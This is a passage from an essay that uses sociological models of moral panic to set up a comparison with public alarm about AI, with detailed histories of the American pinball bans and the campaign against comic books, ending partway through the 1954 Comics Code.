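# Moral panics over pinball, comic books and arcade games as a model for public alarm about AI

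## What a moral panic is and what the model predicts

A moral panic is a surge of public concern, out of proportion to the actual harm, about a person, group or thing that people see as a threat to social values. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the concept in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of English seaside disturbances in the 1960s. The term has since spread to journalism and politics, where, as Garland observed in *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), it is a stock reply to an exaggerated fear. A media panic is a moral panic about a new medium or form of entertainment, usually out of concern for the young. Some writers claim that alarm over any new technology follows a predictable "panic cycle" in which it rises, peaks and fades. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, May 2023) makes that claim about generative AI,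 the software that produces text, images and music on request.

In an introduction to the 2002 edition of his book, Cohen explained that the label "moral panic" implies exaggeration, either of the thing itself or of its importance compared with more serious problems. The label does not mean that nothing happened.

### Cohen's sequence

Easter Sunday in 1964 was the coldest for eighty years. Over that weekend, bored teenagers in Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England, scuffled on the pavements, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts. One boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Some of the teenagers belonged to rival youth styles, the Mods and the Rockers. On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report on the story, which the *Daily Telegraph* ran under the headline "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups".

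Cohen compared what followed to a community's response to a hurricane or a flood. Disaster researchers had divided such responses into phases, which he condensed to four: warning, impact, inventory and reaction. The scuffles were the impact. During the inventory, people form a first picture of what has happened, and most of Britain got that picture from the press. According to Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), the newspapers exaggerated who had done what, predicted dire consequences if nobody acted, and turned the words "Mod" and "Rocker" into symbols of menace.

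Cohen traced the exaggeration item by item. Some reports claimed that crowds had smashed "all the dance halls near the seafront" when there was only one. Brighton's papers described deserted beaches on a day when bad weather had emptied them. A boy in Margate told the magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, and people repeated the story as proof that these youths were too rich to be affected by fines. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque. Someone was still telling Cohen the original version at a magistrates' conference in 1968.

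Moral entrepreneurs come next. Cohen took the term from the sociologist Howard Becker, who used it for people or groups who campaign for society to recognise something as wrong and suppress it. In Cohen's account, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" lead the moral defence, while accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The group they denounce becomes a folk devil, the figure that the panic blames for the threat.

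By this point the public is watching for more of the same, which Cohen calls sensitization. Two days after trouble at Margate in May 1964, 23 boys appeared before the West Ham magistrates for pushing and shouting outside a dance hall, and a London evening paper presented them as a "Mod crowd". When three boys drowned after a punt overturned at Reading, the *Telegraph* headline was "Mods and Rockers See Three Drown", though the youths on the bank had been as peaceful as the other holidaymakers.

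Official reaction then spreads and becomes harsher. Responsibility for the seaside disturbances moved up from local police to Scotland Yard, the Home Office and Parliament, and the Royal Air Force flew police to the resorts. The reaction also extended to beatniks. Councillors in Brighton proposed hosing them off the beach, although the Chief Constable had said a few weeks before Clacton that they were no nuisance. Critcher records that Parliament strengthened a drugs measure it was already considering and introduced another on criminal damage as a direct response. Cohen thought both measures were as much a ritual as a remedy.

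The condition that caused the concern finally "disappears, submerges or deteriorates", as Cohen puts it, but the new controls may remain. Garland argues that successive panics build "infrastructures of regulation and control that persist long after the initial episode". He also cautions that it is easy to attribute a law to panic when it was a reasonable response to an underlying problem, and often hard to tell which it was, a caution that applies to every historical case.

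Cohen argued that the reaction to delinquency can increase it, because young people whom the press and the courts treat as outlaws may start to behave like outlaws. This effect proved difficult to demonstrate, and by 2002 Cohen was calling the connection between panics and folk devils the weakest in his book. His description of the reaction itself has held up better. Critcher reviewed 35 years of case studies and found that the same groups of campaigners, professionals, journalists and politicians kept recurring, and that the panics repeatedly led to new, often symbolic laws.

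### Five criteria, and the panic over a medium

Cohen described moral panic as a process, whereas the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda drew up a checklist in 1994. In Critcher's summary, an episode must show concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. Concern is worry about a group's behaviour, visible in opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying. Hostility means that people come to see the group as an enemy of respectable society. Consensus means that at least a sizeable part of the public broadly agrees that the threat is real and serious. Disproportion means that the alarm exceeds the measured harm. Volatility means that the episode erupts suddenly and subsides as fast.

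The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s illustrates the criteria. After a boy named Adam Walsh was abducted and murdered in Florida in 1981, activists claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. Federal laws of 1982 and 1984 created a national system for recording missing persons and a national centre for missing and exploited children. From 1985 journalists attacked the figures and attention declined, but the centre was by then an established institution and continued to operate.

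Disproportion is the most important of the five criteria, because without it there is only concern. Cohen thought that one could often check it by ordinary means. If there are about 200 false asylum claims a year, for example, talk of a country "flooded" with bogus claimants is out of proportion. He conceded that statistics cannot capture what an event means to people, and critics object that the word "panic" assumes the disproportion that the measurement is meant to establish. Garland would add two elements, moral soul-searching and the conviction that the conduct is a symptom of something larger, which he sums up as "It's not just this".

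A medium makes an odd folk devil. It has no face, and the people who use it are usually the ones whom the campaigners want to protect. The media scholar Kirsten Drotner therefore described the media panic as a type of its own in 1999, with five features that Critcher, in *Screen Savers*, quotes and applies to film and video games:

- Older media start the discussion of the new one and carry it on.
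- The discussion is emotional and polarised, and the hostile side is the more visible.
- Adults conduct it, about children and young people whom they seldom consult.
- Many of those who speak have a professional stake, as librarians, critics or academics.
- It runs like a story, from a beginning that is often a single case, through a peak at which public bodies or professionals intervene, to a fading-out in which the problem seems resolved.

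Film fits most of this, but not all. Critcher found no notorious incident at the start, and the opening of cinemas was enough to provoke alarm. Reactions also differed between countries. In Britain the debate ran for decades, partly in committees, and included a good deal of calm argument, so one historian of children and early cinema denies that it was a moral panic in the classic sense. The United States did have a panic, in which a Catholic campaign threatened boycotts and the industry adopted the Hays Code, a set of moral prohibitions that governed American films until the late 1960s.

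### Orben's cycle: the question nobody finishes answering

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16 who followed crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted, and that many took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She reported that the heavier consumers were more nervous and fearful, and had worse general health and more disturbed eating and sleep. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with this study and describes how quickly radio had spread. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day.

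Hardly anyone now worries about radio drama, and many parents would rather their children listened to it than used a phone. Orben, a psychologist, asks why such fears keep returning and why research keeps failing to settle them. She explains this with a four-stage cycle that she names after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must forever roll a boulder uphill, only for it to roll back down.

The cycle begins with panic creation. A technology spreads quickly, especially among young people, and people assume that it affects everyone the same way and that society can do little to steer it. They then link it to a trend that already worries them, such as youth violence or teenage depression.

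In the next stage, political outsourcing, politicians gain credit for standing up to an industry on behalf of children but leave scientists to find an answer. Researchers have reason to accept because the work brings them money, prestige and attention.

Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Scientists have no shared theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with each one. They first ask whether the whole technology harms children in general. Later they ask which children are affected, by which content, and which way the cause runs, since unhappy children may seek out the medium. Researchers largely abandon this progress when the next technology appears. They have asked about addiction to radio, comic books, television, video games and social media in turn.

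The last stage brings no progress and a new panic. Evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology draws the public's attention, and the old worry fades. In Orben's account, evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases; "society simply moves on". The end of a panic therefore doesn't show whether the worry was justified. Despite past false alarms, Orben expects that somebody will eventually invent a harmful technology, and she wants research that can spot it early.

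### The Tech Panic Cycle: the fear that wears off

Grady and Castro's account has a happier ending. The Center for Data Innovation, which Castro directed, published their paper, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, promoted it. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* gives the foundation's mission as promoting policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity", which is relevant when reading the advice.

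Grady and Castro's cycle also has four stages. In Trusting Beginnings, only inventors and specialists know the tool, and fear is low until critics raise the first alarm. In Rising Panic, the fears spread through the press to lawmakers, often with threatened industries in the lead, and reach a "height of hysteria". In Deflating Fears, the public starts using the tool and finds that many of the predicted harms do not occur. In Moving On, the tool is ordinary, people ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists turn to something newer. Grady and Castro base the pattern on printed books, recorded sound and film, and attribute it to four forces: elitism, legacy industries, "antitech crusaders" and the news media.

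In May 2023 they placed generative AI in Rising Panic, short of the peak. They cited lurid headlines, a rush by European lawmakers to amend the EU's AI Act, and an open letter with more than 25,000 signatures that called for a pause in AI development. They predicted that fear would peak and then decline as the public grew familiar with the technology. Polls can test this prediction. They advised policymakers to halt any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the final stage. They accepted that some concerns were legitimate, including deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) and intellectual property, and wanted any necessary rules to target actual harms.

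The two cycles look similar but differ on why alarm ends. Grady and Castro think people stop worrying because experience shows them that their fears were overblown. In Orben's account, people move on to worrying about a newer technology, and researchers leave the question about the old one unresolved. The fact that people no longer worry about radio is therefore evidence that it was harmless if Grady and Castro are right, but very little evidence if Orben is.

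Grady and Castro's own cases do not prove them right. They quote the British Home Secretary Herbert Samuel, who blamed films for juvenile delinquency in 1916 and told Parliament in 1932 that without the cinema there would probably be more crime. But film censors had been at work in Britain since 1913, so he changed his mind after nearly two decades of control over what children could see. The American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942 and wound the ban down in return for royalties, so the fear of recorded music ended in a bargain. Familiarity may have helped in both cases, but so did rules and money, and their cycle does not include either as a separate factor.

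Orben also differs from Grady and Castro in her practical advice. They would have legislators hold off until the last stage, which requires knowing the current stage, but they do not say how long each stage lasts. Film took about three decades to pass through their cycle, and print took centuries. Orben draws on the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, society has arranged itself around it and control has become slow and expensive. She therefore suggests early, provisional policies that researchers monitor and governments correct.

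### Eight questions for any alarm

These accounts supply a common set of questions for cases as far apart as a pinball table and a chatbot.

1. What set the alarm off? Cohen starts from an incident, and Drotner often finds a single case, but film shows that novelty can be enough.
2. Who raised it? The usual candidates are moral entrepreneurs, professionals with a stake, rival industries and the press.
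3. Who was said to be harmed? In a media panic it is nearly always the young, with adults speaking for them.
4. By what mechanism? Critics of film and radio feared imitation of crime, addiction, lost sleep and confusion between fantasy and reality.
5. On what evidence? Any finding of disproportion depends on the answer.
6. What did the law do, and did the law outlast the concern?
7. What did the industry do? Film companies turned to self-regulation, rules that an industry imposes on itself, often to head off a law.
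8. How did it end? Critcher lists four routes: a newer problem displaces the old one, a law appears to resolve it, controls reduce the trouble itself, or opponents discredit the people who raised the alarm.

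## Pinball: banned in the 1940s, legal again in the 1970s

Several large American cities banned pinball in the 1930s and 1940s, and most of them did not allow it again until the 1970s. Pinball in the 1930s was often a gambling game, and shopkeepers routinely paid out cash on it, though people now tend to tell the story as a joke about officials who were afraid of a toy. Those who raised the alarm had good evidence for their complaint about gambling and racketeering, but very little for their claim that pinball corrupted children.

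### How the early machines worked

The first coin-operated pinball machines appeared in 1931. One early success was *Baffle Ball*, which David Gottlieb's company made in Chicago. WBEZ's *Jackpot! Chicago’s Hold On Pinball Industry And Artistry* describes how the player pulled back a plunger, let go and hoped that the ball would bounce into the right hole. Pins on the sloping board knocked the ball off course. The machines had no flippers, the button-operated bats that now hit the ball back up the table, so after the launch a player could do little except nudge the cabinet.

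Players with good scores could win cigars, free drinks, game credits or money, according to *The Mob, the Mayor, and Pinball* (Schiess, 2016). The storekeeper handed over the prizes even when a card on the machine read "for amusement only". Some machines paid out coins automatically. As cities outlawed those, manufacturers turned to free games, which looked more innocent. *Gambling, Pingames & the Shifting Sands of Manufacturer Perspectives* (Baldridge, Doellefeld and Kriesel, 2018) explains how a free game became cash. The machine counted the games a player had won, the storekeeper bought them back, and a "knock-off" switch reset the counter to zero. A typical machine could store 75 free games, but Baldridge and colleagues note that the horse-racing models could store 899, far more than anyone would stay to play. Owners could also convert many machines between modes by changing a plug inside,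 so a policeman looking at a machine from the outside could not always tell which kind it was.

Gambling, in the usual American definition, means paying for a chance to win a prize. Pinball players paid to play, but New York's courts argued for years about whether the game depended on chance and whether players won a prize. In 1933 the police arrested Benjamin Chester, a Harlem man, for gambling on bagatelle, a close ancestor of pinball. According to Arcadology's *Pinball Panic*, he escaped punishment by beating a court officer's score in court to show that the game took skill.

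The New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, considered pinball prizes in *In re Mapakarakes* (1938). A police officer had agreed with a shopkeeper on a cash prize for a certain score, failed to reach it, and arrested the shopkeeper anyway. The judge wrote that pinball machines were illegal only when somebody bet on them. The police therefore needed evidence of betting to act against a machine.

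### LaGuardia's campaign in New York

Fiorello LaGuardia became mayor of New York in 1934 after promising to clean up the city. He went after slot machines first and came to see pinball as their replacement. The first measure against pinball followed a letter from the head of a Brooklyn civic association, who had collected mothers' complaints about lost lunch money. Three days later, according to Arcadology, LaGuardia and one of his commissioners banned games that gave prizes, and a court upheld the ban in February 1936. In 1940 the mayor had the police set up a "Pinball Squad" of 15 plain-clothes officers to look for evidence of gambling.

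LaGuardia's main accusations were that pinball was a racket "dominated by interests heavily tainted with criminality" and that it took millions of dollars a year from schoolchildren, in "nickels and dimes given them as lunch money".

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 gave LaGuardia another argument. The police department had just failed to get priority for brass buttons, and he pointed out that one pinball machine contained eleven ounces of brass, enough for 77 buttons. He said it was "infinitely preferable that the metal in these evil contraptions" should go into arms and bullets. His campaign was already about six years old, so the war cannot explain why it began, but it gave him a reason to seize the machines without having to prove anything about children or gangsters.

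The ban came from a magistrate, Ambrose Haddock, who ruled in a criminal case that merely possessing a pinball machine was an offence. The police no longer had to catch anybody betting. According to Arcadology, Haddock reasoned that amusement was itself a thing of value, so a machine that paid nothing still offered a prize. Popular histories often credit the ban to the city council instead. Klein (2016), in *That Time America Outlawed Pinball*, writes that the council approved it on 21 January 1942. LaGuardia had asked the council for a law the month before, but the ruling made one unnecessary.

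The police started collecting machines at once. A photograph caption, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle's *Pinball cleanup* (1942), records more than 900 picked up in Brooklyn by the night of 22 January, with the borough about half done. On 2 February, The New York Times' *Pinball Machines to Help Win War* (1942) reported that 2,450 machines were going to the war effort. Arcadology gives a total of nearly 3,200 machines and 1,624 summonses within two weeks, and The Daily Beast's *How the Mob Made Pinball Public Enemy 1 in the 1940s* gives similar figures for three weeks. Baldridge and colleagues list three hauls that add up to 8,550, but these look like overlapping police counts of the same machines. New York had an estimated 11,000 to 12,000 machines, so the police probably seized a little over a quarter of them, while operators hurried to get others off the street.

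LaGuardia publicized the confiscations by posing with a sledgehammer among the machines. The city turned the machines' wooden legs into more than 2,000 police clubs.

### What the case against pinball rested on

Savoy Vending, a distributor, asked a court to stop the seizures, and the city responded with a thick bundle of sworn statements from the mayor, the police commissioner, the district attorneys, a family-court judge, school principals, and officials of societies for preventing crime and cruelty to children. Cohen found much the same mix of moral entrepreneurs and accredited experts in the English seaside panic. The New York Supreme Court's *Savoy Vending Co. v. Valentine* (1942) summarises their evidence and shows where it was strong and where it was weak. The judge was not detached, and he wrote of "vicious contraptions" and praised the city's lawyers for a masterly job.

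The design of the machines was evidence of gambling. They flashed winning scores, let the owner change how many points a player needed to win, and kept a running record of winning scores that the distributor could use to see what the shopkeeper had paid out. There would be no reason to record payouts on a game meant only for amusement. In a later case, from the 1950s, federal agents testified that an Illinois tavern owner, Walter Korpan, had paid them for winning combinations on his machines. The United States Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in 1957 that pinball machines on which winners received cash, premiums or tokens were subject to the federal tax on gambling devices, while machines played purely for amusement were not.

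Organised crime was involved too, although the evidence is better for extortion than for ownership. The Daily Beast quotes the Brooklyn district attorney, who testified in 1948 that Murder, Inc., a notorious gang, assigned territories to people it owed favours, and that they ran "more or less a shakedown racket" on the pinball trade. The writer Russell Shorto, whose family belonged to the mob in a small Pennsylvania town, has explained that pinball appealed to the mob because nobody could check how many coins had gone into a machine, whereas a cigarette machine's takings had to match the cigarettes sold.

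Claims about the manufacturers are harder to judge. In 1961 the Gottlieb company implied to Illinois legislators that its rival Bally had criminal connections. Bally denied it, and some senators suspected Gottlieb of trying to damage a competitor. Racketeers plainly took money from pinball, but LaGuardia's claim that they dominated the whole business rested largely on the word of officials who were trying to close it down.

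The claim about children had some basis in fact. Many machines stood in candy stores within a block of a school, and some were played only by schoolchildren, at lunch hour and after three in the afternoon. The judge in the Savoy case went much further and said that losing lunch money led to lying, stealing and "hardened criminality". He supported this with the story of a high school student from a poor family who had lost four Saturdays' wages on a machine near his job but had stolen nothing. He also cited a statistic that youths aged 16 to 18 made up five per cent of the city's population but reportedly committed more than thirty per cent of its burglaries. That figure does not show whether any of the burglars played pinball. The opinion does not compare children who played with children who did not, or crime rates before and after the machines arrived.

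The evidence for the lunch-money claim is similarly incomplete. The New York Supreme Court put the industry's takings in the city at more than $20 million a year. That is 90 to 100 nickels a day for each of the 11,000 to 12,000 machines, which is believable. But adults also played, many of them in bars and bowling alleys, and the opinion doesn't estimate how much of the money came from children.

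Scientific studies played almost no part in banning pinball or in making it legal again. The judge wrote that public agencies had "studied and investigated" the machines for years, but he described only the experience of police officers, principals and charity workers. Mary Preston's 1941 study of radio drama had faults, but it did examine several hundred children. Pinball therefore does not fit Orben's cycle, in which politicians hand the question to scientists and wait for an answer. The officials believed they already had the answer, and nobody tested it, either then or when the bans ended.

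### Los Angeles and Chicago acted first

Los Angeles and Chicago banned pinball before New York did, although Klein describes them as following New York's lead. Baldridge and colleagues think the first city ban was probably Washington's, in 1936, when the city had 7,500 machines, or about one for every 84 residents.

Los Angeles voters approved a ban on pinball machines in December 1939 by about 161,000 votes to 113,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *From the Archives* (2018). The mayor and his police commission had argued that petty gambling on the machines was so widespread that there were too few police to enforce the law against it. A ban on the machines was easier to enforce because an officer only had to find one. In the newspaper's report of the vote, officials based their case on gambling and did not mention children.

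In March 1937, the Illinois attorney general declared all pinball machines illegal gambling devices. Many city officials objected because the machines brought in substantial licence fees and taxes. The dispute went to the state's Supreme Court, which held in 1942 that certain types of machine could count as gambling devices. WNIJ, a public radio station in the state, reports that the ruling left local officials to decide which ones to ban, and that Chicago, where most of the country's pinball machines were made, had already banned them.

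### The flipper changes the game

In 1947, a month after LaGuardia died, the Gottlieb engineer Harry Mabs introduced the flipper. Players could now catch a falling ball, aim it and keep it in play, and practice made a visible difference.

The change had little immediate effect on the law. Los Angeles had defined the forbidden machine as a table on which pins or other obstacles deflected a moving ball, and a flipper table still fitted that description. In New York, the difficulty was the free game. In *People v. Diotavio* (1953), the New York Court of Special Sessions quoted a state law under which "additional chances or rights to use such machine" could count as a gambling prize, so a machine that paid no cash could still be illegal. Klein describes a plain-clothes patrolman who put a penny into a machine in an East Harlem cigar store in March 1948, won a free play on his sixth shot, and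 arrested the owner for possessing a gambling machine.

Lawmakers also had some reason to stay suspicious, because part of the industry was still building gambling machines. In the late 1940s Bally began promoting "bingo" pinball, which had no flippers. Players tried to land balls in a line of numbered holes, and the bartender paid them for any credits left over. Schiess's rule of thumb is that a pinball machine with a three-digit credit counter was built for gambling. A 1950 federal law, the Johnson Act, restricted the shipment of gambling devices between states, but its wording left a loophole for machines that awarded free games instead of money. Gottlieb told Illinois legislators in 1961 that its own games were purely for amusement and that the bingo machines were the problem. The pinball companies redesigned their machines around each new ruling, and the two leading firms fought each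 other over what should be legal. The film studios had agreed on a common code of conduct, the Hays Code, but the pinball companies did not.

### How the bans ended

Three people challenged the Los Angeles ban: a man who had operated coin machines for more than 22 years, the owner of a bowling centre, and an assistant dean of UCLA's law school who sometimes played at such places. The California Supreme Court ruled for them, five to two, in *Cossack v. City of Los Angeles* (1974).

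In California the legal test was whether skill or chance predominated, which the trial court decided as a question of fact. It found that pinball was mainly a game of chance until flippers arrived, which it dated to 1948, and mainly a game of skill afterwards. It said a good player needed hand-eye coordination, depth perception, reflexes and practice, among other things. The majority of the Supreme Court concluded that the voters of 1939 had meant to ban only games of chance, because the city had filed the ban in its code under "Gambling, Fraud and Deceit" and pinball games of skill did not appear until almost ten years after the vote. The majority added that if the ban did cover games of skill, it would be unconstitutional, because it would arbitrarily single out a few such games while leaving others legal.

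The dissenting judges doubted that history. They argued that players had always tilted the table and varied the strength of the shot, so the old game had also involved skill, and that the ban also covered claw machines, which require a steady hand. Citing a legal textbook and earlier cases, they thought a city could reasonably restrict pinball because it was easily converted to gambling, tempted children and was a "notorious waste of both time and money", a complaint that towns soon made about video arcades. The majority did not need to decide whether pinball harmed children, and did not.

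New York's ban ended two years later, and one shot usually gets the credit. The Amusement and Music Operators Association, the coin-machine trade body, recruited Roger Sharpe, a 26-year-old magazine writer and one of the country's best players, to demonstrate the game to a city council committee in April 1976. He brought two machines in case one failed. 6sqft's *Pinball Prohibition* (2016) relates that the officials distrusted the first and made him play the spare, which he knew less well. His play did not convince them until he correctly predicted where the next ball would go.

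In some retellings, including Untapped New York's *Why Pinball Was Illegal in NYC For 34 Years*, Sharpe steers the ball with the flippers. In his own account, which Klein quotes, he called a shot he made with the plunger, and he joked that it was "either skill or divine intervention". One successful shot is weak evidence of skill in any case. The machines of the 1930s also had plungers, so Sharpe showed much the same thing that Benjamin Chester had shown a court in 1933 and that the dissenters in California had said about the old game.

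The council also had a financial motive, because New York was close to bankruptcy. Gary Stern, the president of the manufacturer Stern Pinball, described it in a 2021 letter, which appears in RePlay Magazine's *Stern Recalls Pinball Bans, Reversals in Letter to RePlay*. He cited a *New York Times* report of 14 May 1976 that the full council had voted 30–6 to end the ban as a way of raising $1.5 million a year in licence fees. The 6–0 vote that 99% Invisible's *For Amusement Only* attributes to the council was probably the committee's. "Economics, not skill, overturned the ban", Stern wrote. That may be too simple, since the demonstration gave councillors a legal reason to do what they also wanted to do for the money. The revenue forecast was also optimistic. At $50 a machine, it required 30,000 machines, and Arcadology counts nearly 10,000 new ones in the city by 1977.

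At the vote, Leon Katz, who led the opposition, raised the old fears again, warning that mobsters would use pinball to launder money from prostitution, drugs and gambling. In Chicago, Mayor Richard J. Daley wanted to legalise and tax the game, but Alderman Edward Burke delayed the change. *Pinball was banned in Chicago, Los Angeles, and New York City* suggests that without Burke the city might have lifted its ban in 1976, the year many accounts give. Stern adds that Bally, Williams and Gottlieb, which all had factories in Chicago, hired a law firm to lobby the council, and he assumes that the jobs at stake helped to persuade it.

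Other cities kept their bans for decades. Oakland, California, banned pinball in the 1930s because people gambled on it. The city did not repeal the ban until 2014, long after the authorities had stopped enforcing it. Kokomo, Indiana, banned pinball in 1955 and kept the ban for 61 years. Wives there had complained that their husbands gambled away entire paychecks, according to NPR's *After 61 Years, Indiana Town Legalizes Pinball*. People seem to have been ignoring the ban for years by the time the council revoked it.

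## Comic books: the campaign, the industry code and the falsified evidence

Between 1940 and 1954, American parents, teachers, clergy and police officers campaigned against comic books, first as bad reading and later as a cause of juvenile crime. Schoolchildren burned comics, cities pressed newsstands to stop selling them, and a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings. In October 1954 most publishers adopted the Comics Code, a strict set of rules, to calm the public and prevent legislation. The campaign's best-known figure was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist. The case against pinball had relied on the word of policemen and school principals, but Wertham said he had clinical research. The library scholar Carol Tilley (2012) showed in *Seducing the Innocent* that he had altered some of it.

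A comic book of the time was a 32-page pamphlet that cost ten cents and told a few stories in colour. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. Tilley wrote on Boing Boing that more than 95 per cent of elementary-school-age children read comics regularly. Nearly all children therefore read comics, whether or not they were delinquent.

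### From an editorial to the bonfires

On 8 May 1940 the *Chicago Daily News* printed "A National Disgrace", an editorial by Sterling North, a well-known children's author. In the extract on Pessimists Archive, North complained that comics strained children's eyes and spoiled their sense of colour, and that their "hypodermic injection of sex and murder" made children impatient with better stories. He proposed good children's literature as the remedy. According to A Crisis of Innocence, an online exhibit from a Toronto university library, the newspaper's printers could not keep up with requests for copies.

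*The Anti-Comics Backlash in the Press and the Academy*, from A Crisis of Innocence, describes other early critics, including an English teacher who diagnosed an epidemic of "comicitis" and a magazine writer who feared that superheroes would teach children to admire dictators. Juvenile crime became the main concern only after the war. In 1947 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, partly blamed the previous year's 108,000 juvenile arrests on low standards in films, radio, newspapers and comics. Police and prison officials then made similar claims, according to *The "Red-Hot Thrill"* (2013), a history of this stage of the campaign. That October the mayor of Chicago ordered distributors to stop circulating *Crime Does Not Pay*, the title that had made crime comics popular.

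The general public joined the campaign against comics in March 1948. On a national radio programme, the drama critic John Mason Brown called comics "the marijuana of the nursery", and some 6,000 listeners wrote in, most of them favourably. Wertham, who directed the Lafargue Clinic, a low-cost psychiatric clinic in Harlem, then held a symposium on the "psychopathology" of comic books. A week later, *Collier's* magazine published his findings for a wide readership. He said comics had been "a distinct influencing factor" in the case of every delinquent or disturbed child he and his colleagues had studied.

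The folklorist Gershon Legman also spoke at the symposium. Time's *Puddles of Blood* reported his calculation that a city child who was six in 1938 had since seen at least 18,000 pictures of beatings, shootings, stranglings and the like. Legman had assumed one violent scene per page.

The Supreme Court made legal bans harder to impose just as demand for them was growing. Ten days after the symposium, in *Winters v. New York*, it struck down a state law against magazines made up of stories of "bloodshed, lust or crime". The judges found the wording too vague for a bookseller to know what it covered. The ruling also invalidated similar laws in 18 other states.

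Some places passed new laws anyway. Los Angeles County banned the sale of crime comics to anyone under 18, and the California Supreme Court struck down a later version of that ban in 1959. More often, officials used persuasion backed by threats. In Detroit, the police department's censor bureau screened the 380 titles on sale and sent about 80 to the county prosecutor, whose office declared 48 of them illegal. The distributors withdrew those 48 to avoid prosecution, so no court ruled on whether the prosecutor was right. Several publishers then began sending advance copies to Detroit for review. The New York Pharmaceutical Association asked its 6,900 member drugstores to stop selling comics until publishers accepted the standards of a Catholic decency group.

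Comic book burnings began the same year. Schoolchildren in Spencer, West Virginia, burned about 2,000 comics in October 1948, and pupils at a Catholic school in Binghamton, New York, held a similar bonfire in December. Adults organised or encouraged both.

A citizens' committee in Cincinnati, with members from churches, schools, libraries and two universities, graded comics on a 44-point scale. Its first published list covered 555 comics from 1949 and rated 57 per cent suitable for children and 12 per cent "very objectionable". The committee concluded that nobody should condemn comics wholesale. Its later lists give the campaigners some support, because by 1953 the suitable share had fallen to 54 per cent and the "very objectionable" share had grown to 14 per cent. The committee attributed the change to new horror, war and mystery titles.

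### Two inquiries that found no link

In 1950, before the famous hearings, a Senate committee on organised crime under Estes Kefauver sent questionnaires about comics and crime to 64 public officials, eight child-guidance experts and ten comic book publishers. Most of those who replied rejected a link between the two, according to *The Fifth Horseman* (2013), which covers the federal investigations. Hoover now doubted that delinquency would decline if children could not get comics. Wertham, who had advised Kefauver, was furious that the committee published the replies without investigating further. He wrote that Superman "always seemed to get the best of" investigating committees.

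A committee of New York State legislators had also been studying comics. Its chairman told a House inquiry in December 1952 that the committee had failed to prove any relation between comics and juvenile crime, and had only a "general feeling" that such reading was very bad for children.

### The hearings of 1954

Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent* in the spring of 1954. The book was written for general readers, without footnotes or a bibliography, and argued that crime comics were corrupting children. By "crime comics" he meant any comic that depicted a crime, whatever its setting, which included Superman and many cartoon-animal comics. Tilley notes that he opposed outright censorship and wanted the government to restrict sales to younger children. The National Education Association, the largest teachers' organisation, named *Seduction of the Innocent* its book of the year.

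The Senate Subcommittee on Juvenile Delinquency opened its hearings on comics in New York on 21 April. In its opening statement, it said it would be wrong to assume that comics were the major cause of delinquency and equally wrong to say they had no effect. Wertham testified that afternoon, and the subcommittee's transcript, *Afternoon Session*, contains a careful claim alongside some careless ones. He said that nobody who knew the research would call comics the only cause of delinquency, but that they were "an important contributing factor in many cases" and that the child they affected was "primarily the normal child".

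As an example, he described a school of about 1,800 pupils in a town he would not name in public. Boys there had broken one pupil's arm and knocked another unconscious, and 26 girls had become pregnant in a year. He said most of those involved were avid comic book readers. He did not compare the school with any other, although pupils at other schools read comics too.

William Gaines, who published the horror titles *Tales from the Crypt* and *The Vault of Horror* under the EC label, testified the same afternoon. Kefauver held up one of his covers, which showed a man with an axe and a woman's severed head, and asked whether he thought it was in good taste. Gaines said he did, for the cover of a horror comic. The exchange reached the front page of *The New York Times* and damaged the industry more than any statistic did.

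The committee's March 1955 interim report was much milder about delinquency than the campaign had been. It found that most experts thought crime and horror comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted, law-abiding child delinquent, and that heavy reading was more likely to be a symptom of emotional trouble than its cause. But the senators thought such comics might give "suggestion, support, and sanction" to children who were already disturbed or delinquent. They estimated that crime and horror made up about a fifth of all comic books. Wertham had testified that crime comics were the overwhelming majority, though much of the difference came from his broader definition.

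The senators also "flatly" rejected government censorship and asked for research that would follow children over several years. But they thought publishers should not wait for proof before removing whatever might do harm, because the country should not take the "calculated risk" of feeding children crime and horror. If self-regulation failed, they warned, "other ways and means must- and will- be found". Unlike the politicians in Orben's cycle, the senators pressed the industry to act before the research was done.

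### The Comics Code

The publishers had tried to regulate themselves once before. In July 1948 a trade association announced a six-point code that banned sadistic torture, "sexy, wanton comics" and any glorification of crime. Only 12 publishers signed up, and they produced less than a third of all comics. Dell, the largest publisher, refused because it did not want other firms' crime comics to benefit from sharing a seal with its harmless titles. By 1950 so many members had left that the association could no longer afford to review anything. The remaining members kept printing the seal on comics that nobody had checked, including some that the senators found highly objectionable.

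In the autumn of 1954 the publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America, with John Goldwater of Archie Comics as president. On 26 October they adopted its code, which built on the 1948 rules and Hollywood's Hays Code. They hired Charles Murphy, a former New York magistrate, to run the scheme, and his staff read every member's comics before printing.

The Code, which the Senate committee reprinted in full, had 32 numbered rules on stories and pictures and nine on advertising. Good had to triumph over evil "in every instance". Police officers, judges and government officials could never appear in a way that created disrespect for authority. No title could contain the word "horror" or "terror", and the word "crime" could not be printed much larger than the other words in a title. The Code prohibited vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead. Artists had to draw women "without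 exaggeration of any physical qualities", and writers could not present divorce as desirable.

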